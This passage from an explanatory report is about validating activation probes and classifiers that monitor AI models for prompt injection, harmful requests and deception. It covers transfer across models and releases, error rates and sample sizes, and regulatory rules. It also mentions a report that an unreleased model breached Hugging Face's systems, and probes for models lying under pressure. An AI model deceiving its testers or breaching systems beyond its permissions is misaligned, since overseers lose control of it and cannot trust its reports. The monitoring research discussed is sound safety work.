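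This distinction matters for an anchored probe because it measures distances. Suppose a probe flags any prompt within 30 degrees of a harmful anchor, and a prompt is 20 degrees away in one model but 35 in another. The probe would miss the prompt in the second model, even if the harmful anchor were its nearest neighbour in both. When nearest neighbours match across two models, a probe can therefore keep much of its ranking of prompts but still need a new threshold.

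*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they are similar mainly in how they process the input, and less so in the later stages, where they reach a decision. On one common measure, models with random weights resembled each other more (0.864) than trained models did (0.612), so some of the similarity must come from the shared architecture rather than from training.

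The results of Bakker and Louizos support a limited form of convergence. In one test, they hid which anchor was which and tried to match the anchors between two models using only the angles among them. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance, so the models share some structure. But between different families, they matched only 5% to 10%. The mathematics probe's failure on GPT-OSS also shows that two capable models can represent the same property in incompatible ways.

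### Successive releases from one developer

The most common case for operators is a new release from the same developer. With each new version of Gemini, for example, Google must check whether its existing probes still work. Few published studies test this. Duan counts only changes that keep the architecture as updates, which excludes most new generations, and none of the other studies here follows a single probe through successive releases.

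The pool of six models offers some indirect evidence about new versions because it includes Qwen2.5 and its successor, Qwen3. Bakker and Louizos put the three Qwen models in one group and the Llama and Mistral models in another. Safety probes had an average AUROC of 0.812 when moved within a group and 0.815 when moved between groups. Pairs with the same family name, such as two sizes of Qwen2.5, did slightly better, at 0.849 compared with 0.808 for all other pairs. A shared developer gave little or no advantage, although the Llama and Mistral group mixes two developers and none of the comparisons isolates a change of release.

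Behaviour can also change unpredictably between releases. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) tested three successive 70-billion-parameter Llama models on 14 pairs of survey measures. The two older releases matched the sign of the human result in 13 pairs, and the newest matched it in 10. The sample is tiny and the study did not use probes, but its findings do not support assuming that a result for one release will hold for the next.

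## What should be tested before anyone relies on such a method

Suppose a bank runs an agent on a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model and wants a probe to block documents that contain injected instructions. If the bank relies on the probe, it is assuming that the probe detects injected instructions, in the documents customers actually upload, in this exact model, at the bank's chosen threshold, and with drawbacks the bank can accept. Each part of that assumption needs its own test, and a published AUROC covers little of it.

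| Part of the claim | Test | Result that should block use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| It detects the stated property | Compare it with a text-only classifier, and run it on harmless texts that match the attacks in length and layout | It flags the matched harmless texts nearly as often as the attacks | Writing and checking the matched texts |
| On these inputs | Hold out whole datasets and score each kind of input separately | Either error rate exceeds its limit on any important kind | Labelled examples of every kind |
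| In this exact model | Repeat the measurements after any change to the weights | Either error rate exceeds its limit at the existing threshold | Computing time, plus new labels if the old ones no longer apply |
| At this threshold | Count misses and false alarms at the threshold in use | The data can't rule out a miss rate above the limit | Hundreds of harmful examples and thousands of harmless ones |
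| At acceptable cost | Measure the review workload and, for an intervention, over-refusal, general ability and answer quality | The losses exceed the limit | People's time to read flags and answers |

The bank should set the limits before it sees any results. Otherwise it can too easily talk itself into accepting whatever figure comes out.

### The right property on the right inputs

A word-count classifier can score nearly as well as a probe on familiar data, so it makes a quick first comparison. If a text classifier matches the probe on the bank's own documents, the bank should usually choose it, because it will keep working when the model changes.

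A harder test uses matched controls. The tester pairs each attack with a harmless document of the same length and layout that has an instruction in the same place, such as a request to return a form to the local branch. A language model can draft 300 of these, and a person can check them in five hours at one minute each. If the probe flags most of the harmless documents, it is detecting instructions of any kind and will block a lot of ordinary paperwork.

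Holding out whole datasets takes little computing, because a linear probe is quick to refit. Finding labelled examples of every kind of document takes more work. The tester should report each kind separately, since a detector that catches 98% of attacks in seven kinds of document and 30% in an eighth still averages 89.5%.

Missed attacks and false positives should also be reported separately. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, tested two text-only detectors on unfamiliar material. DistilBERT, a small language model, missed many attacks in code, though its false positive rate stayed low. TF-IDF, a word-weighting method, kept catching attacks in code but wrongly flagged many harmless legal texts. A single F1 score for unfamiliar domains hid both failures. The paper also recommends testing on harmless inputs about security, because standard test sets don't show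 how often a detector wrongly flags them.

Even a well-tested detector protects only the traffic it processes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats. An operator can look for such gaps with little effort by sending a few known attacks through every route into the model, including internal ones, and checking that the detector flags each one.

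### The exact model, including how it runs

After fine-tuning or a new release, the operator has to measure both error rates again at the old threshold. The predictions and repairs described earlier don't replace this measurement.

A model's activations can also change while its weights stay the same. Graphics cards process requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the card adds up long lists of numbers. Because the card rounds as it goes, the order affects the result. For example, with three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, since each addition rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01.

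In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained each of 768 probes with one batch size and number format, then tested it with others to measure how much the change affected it. The probes ran on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, and classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not.

The probes changed 0.076% of their verdicts when they read the last token of the prompt, and 2.8% when they read tokens the model had generated, mostly because the generated text itself had changed. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, a quarter of the answers had diverged by the 20th token when only the batch size was changed. Where the two runs had produced different tokens, 12.9% of the verdicts changed, compared with at most 0.15% where the tokens matched.

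A change in accuracy can understate how many verdicts have changed. If 20 verdicts in 1,000 switch from right to wrong and another 20 switch from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same although 40 verdicts have changed. In Khatri's tests, accuracy understated the number of changes by a factor of two to nine. Khatri therefore recommends comparing verdicts one by one and reporting the batch size and number format with the results.

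The tasks were easy and unrelated to safety, so the exact percentages may not hold for a deception probe. Still, operators probably don't need to re-test a probe for every batch size if it reads only prompts. If it reads the model's answers, they need to test it on many answers generated under the conditions of real use.

Comparing a probe's classifications before and after any update requires no labels, so it is a convenient first check. But the comparison has to include enough harmful prompts. If 1 prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a probe could reverse its classification of every harmful prompt and still match its old classifications 99.99% of the time.

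### False alarms when harm is rare

When harmful prompts are rare, even a detector with a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate runs on a million prompts, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 90 of the harmful prompts but also flags about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct, and reviewing every flag for two minutes would take about 336 hours.

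In general, if a share $p$ of prompts is harmful, and the detector has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

Here that is 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.009999), or about 0.9%.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more harmful prompts. In the bell-curve model used earlier, this detector would have an AUROC of 0.995, and a threshold strict enough to reduce its false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would also reduce its recall from 90% to about 46%. The operator would then have only 100 false alarms to review, but the detector would miss about 54 of the 100 harmful prompts.

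Measuring such a low false positive rate takes about 30,000 harmless prompts with no false alarm. Ordinary traffic can supply them, since only about three prompts in 30,000 would be harmful. People need to read only the flagged prompts to find out which are false alarms.

### How many harmful examples a test needs

Harmful examples are the harder ones to find. Suppose an operator wants to show that a detector misses fewer than 1% of harmful prompts. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of testing $n$ harmful prompts without a single miss would be $0.99^n$. To have 95% confidence, the operator needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

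$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

So the operator has to test the detector on 299 harmful prompts with no misses. A plan that allows one miss needs 473 prompts, and one that allows two needs 628. The operator has to choose the plan in advance, because adding prompts after each miss until the result looks good would let too many poor detectors pass.

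As a rule of thumb, ruling out a given miss rate with 95% confidence requires a detector to catch every example in a test of about 3 divided by that rate. Ruling out a 5% miss rate takes about 60 examples, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. Most of the probes in the earlier sections would fail even the 5% test at a strict threshold. A test of 300 examples can also support the weaker claim that recall is above 80%, with the same confidence, if the detector catches at least 252 of them.

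Small tests give imprecise estimates. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), GPT-5.1, used as a detector, caught 46 of 49 adversarial prompts (93.9%), but the lower end of the 95% interval was 83.5%. GPT-4o-mini caught 41 (83.7%), with a lower end of 71.0%. According to the paper, these bounds apply only to its own prompts and attack procedure and don't guarantee anything about real use.

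The calculation assumes that the test prompts are independent examples of what the detector will face. Three hundred rewordings of ten attacks provide much less evidence than 300 different attacks. Finding 300 harmful prompts in ordinary traffic would mean reading about three million prompts, so testers usually write or collect them. Their result applies to that collection rather than to ordinary traffic. If the bank wants the same assurance for each of eight kinds of document, it needs about 2,400 attacks.

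Tests on ordinary inputs do not cover inputs or models that someone has optimised against the detector.

### When there are only a few positive examples

For some properties, nobody can collect 300 genuine cases. A developer might have thousands of honest answers from a model but only three confirmed lies. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied how to train a probe in this situation. They used spam emails with Gemma-2-9B, and dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B on MASK, a benchmark that establishes what the model believes and then pressures it to say something else.

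They compared two ways of training with the same few positives. One used an equal number of negatives, and the other used every negative they had (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). The table shows the average gain from using all the negatives, for the five best types of probe. Recall is measured at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Test | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in recall (points) |
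|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 |
| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 |

Extra negative examples help most when positive ones are very scarce, and they take no effort to label if nearly all ordinary behaviour is harmless. But they slightly reduced recall on text messages, which differ from the emails in the training data.

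Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write new spam from one to ten real examples. Doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by about 10 points, roughly as much as doubling the number of real examples. Performance fell when they increased the positives ten- or twentyfold, especially if they had started with very few real emails. The probes had apparently begun to learn GPT-4o-mini's style, and some of the generated emails were nearly identical.

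These results concern training a probe, which is easier than validating one. Tyagi and Heimersheim could measure recall because they had plenty of spam and dishonest answers left over for testing. A developer with only ten real cases could train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each case has been used as the test. But even if the probe catches all ten, its true recall could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. If there are only three cases and it catches them all, true recall could be as low as 37%.

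A developer with few real positive cases should save as many of them as possible for testing, and train the probe mainly on synthetic or deliberately provoked examples, along with real negatives. Because negatives are plentiful, the developer can still measure the false positive rate precisely. People can then review what the probe flags and add confirmed cases to the test set.

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged prompts is a poor way to find misses. In the earlier example, 10 harmful prompts remain among about 990,000 unflagged ones, so a reviewer who reads 10,000 of them at random has only about a 10% chance of finding any. Reviewing prompts that score just below the threshold works better, but it won't find harmful prompts that the probe scores as clearly safe.

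### What an intervention needs in addition

The tester has to run the same prompts with and without a steering vector or weight edit to find out what it damages. The four scores used for the Safety Direction Adapter are a good starting point, but the test of general ability should include written answers, because multiple-choice scores did not show the damage in the re-test by Si and colleagues.

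By the same sample-size rule, if the intervention spoils none of 300 randomly chosen good answers, the operator can be 95% confident that it spoils fewer than 1% of such answers. Even a rate near 1% may be too high for a large service, since it would mean about 10,000 spoiled answers a day at a million harmless requests.

Tests should include a separate sample of harmless requests that sound dangerous, because ordinary traffic contains few of them and an intervention meant to increase refusals is likely to do the most damage on these requests. People should also read some of the answers, because the language models used to judge them can give conflicting judgments, as they did for the Safety Direction Adapter.

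### A first filter, a sole safeguard or part of a safety case

How strict these tests should be depends on what happens after a flag, and on what else would catch a miss.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage system like the ones discussed earlier, in which a classifier that uses little compute selects what goes to one that uses more. A flag at the first stage doesn't lead to a refusal, so more false alarms are acceptable there. In the million-prompt example, the second stage would receive about 10,000 prompts. If it caught 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, the system would catch 81 of the 100 harmful prompts and raise about 100 false alarms.

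This assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if the same prompts are hard for both. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) offers some support for combining them, since its probes appeared to pick up signals that external classifiers missed, and using both improved performance.

A probe used as a first filter mainly needs high recall on every important kind of input, because inputs it passes never reach the stronger check. Its false positive rate only has to be low enough that the operator can run the stronger check on everything it flags. Putting a poor filter in front of a check that used to run on every input makes the system less safe. A probe that only adds flags to those of an existing system can't cause new misses in this way, so the operator can start using it with much less testing.

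A method used as the only safeguard has to pass every test in the table, and the operator should judge it by the lower end of the confidence interval. Determined attackers also need to test it. Even a perfect result on 300 prompts is consistent with a miss rate of nearly 1%, and an attacker who succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. That risk may be acceptable when the attacker wants spam, but not when they want help with a biological weapon.

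A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers may want to include a deception probe's negative result as evidence. Suppose their other evidence leaves a 10% chance that the model is deceiving its testers, and the probe rarely flags an honest model. If the probe would catch such deception 90% of the time, a negative result reduces the chance to about 1%. If it would catch it only half the time, the chance is still about 5%. Developers can't tell how much a negative result reduces the chance of deception without knowing the probe's recall, which is how often it catches deception when it is present.

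A probe used as evidence in this way therefore needs a recall estimate for the kind of deception at issue, which is difficult to get when real cases are scarce. The safety case should also record the checkpoint, the threshold and how the model was run, and list the changes that would invalidate the result. A probe that raises a well-supported alarm can still be useful without all this, because investigators can check the alarm by other means.

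### Does testing remove the advantage of speed?

People who build these methods can reasonably object that so much testing takes away the speed that makes them useful. A company that discovers a new attack can have a probe running the same day. If testing takes a month, its users go unprotected in the meantime, and the company has to repeat the tests with the next model update. Small companies might give up on probes, or put off useful updates to avoid re-testing.

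In its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, OpenAI expects that many safeguards can be reused, so most new deployments may need few new safeguards and little extra stress-testing. This is reasonable for a filter that reads only text. But an old probe can behave differently on a fine-tuned model, so its old test results may not apply even if its code is unchanged.

Repeating the tests also takes much less work than running them the first time, because most of the work is in collecting and labelling the prompts. The operator can reuse those prompts, along with every label that doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Processing them again is quick. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion operations per token, so a graphics card that performs 100 trillion operations a second can process 30,000 prompts of 500 tokens each in 40 minutes.

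The objection is strongest in an emergency. A company under attack can start by using the new probe to flag extra prompts for review, then let it block prompts once tests support it. It might reasonably let the probe block sooner if the attack is serious and false alarms do little harm. But the objection doesn't justify removing an older safeguard before anyone has tested the new one.

### What rules and companies currently require

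The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may demonstrate compliance in other ways, and that the European Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* reproduces the Code's safety chapter, whose lead drafters assumed it would cover only 5 to 15 companies.

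The chapter requires signatories to test their safeguards more thoroughly the more their case for acceptable risk depends on them. They must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely they are to become more or less effective. The definition of a rigorous evaluation gives large enough samples and control of spurious correlations as examples of good practice. These general duties support most of the tests above.

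However, the chapter mentions activations only in a list of things that evaluators may need to access, and it does not mention probes or other activation monitors as a safeguard. It sets no minimum recall and gives no specific rule for re-testing a monitor after fine-tuning or quantization.

The rules on updates could still lead to re-testing. A company must revise its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for acceptable risk. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must complete a full new risk assessment before it releases the changed version. The rules list further training that materially changes what the model can or tends to do as one example.

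A company could follow this rule and still rely on a stale probe. Suppose a small round of fine-tuning leaves the model's abilities unchanged but makes the probe miss half of the attacks it used to catch. The rule doesn't clearly require the company to test the probe until it has grounds to believe that its safeguard has weakened, but it won't have those grounds until it runs the test. The Code also requires the company to list foreseeable conditions under which its case would no longer hold. The company could address this problem by listing any change to the weights of a model whose monitor it relies on.

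In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits to choosing a way to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and a threshold for what counts as effective enough. The framework lists activation steering as a possible safeguard and suggests testing monitoring systems for precision and recall. It also covers significant deployment changes, such as letting customers fine-tune a model, if they mean the existing safeguards report no longer reasonably applies.

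The rules for modified models in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework focus on capability. If OpenAI has judged that a model is below the "High" capability level, fine-tuned or quantized versions ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. This exemption doesn't cover models that have reached the High level. A probe can fail even when a modified model is no more capable than the original, so increased capability is the wrong trigger for re-testing it. The framework's sections on measuring capabilities and choosing safeguards include no rule for re-testing internal monitors after a change in weights.

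OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with the EU Code and a California law, commits it to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its argument that risk is acceptable may no longer hold. The framework's section on safety mitigations lists classifiers, automated detection and human review as monitoring tools, but does not separately require activation probes. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company must revise its model reports if further training changes a model's capabilities.

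These requirements may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company retrained a classifier that had been blocking too many harmless biology questions. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful content and allowed more legitimate work. A probe needs the same two checks when the underlying model changes, even if the probe itself has not.
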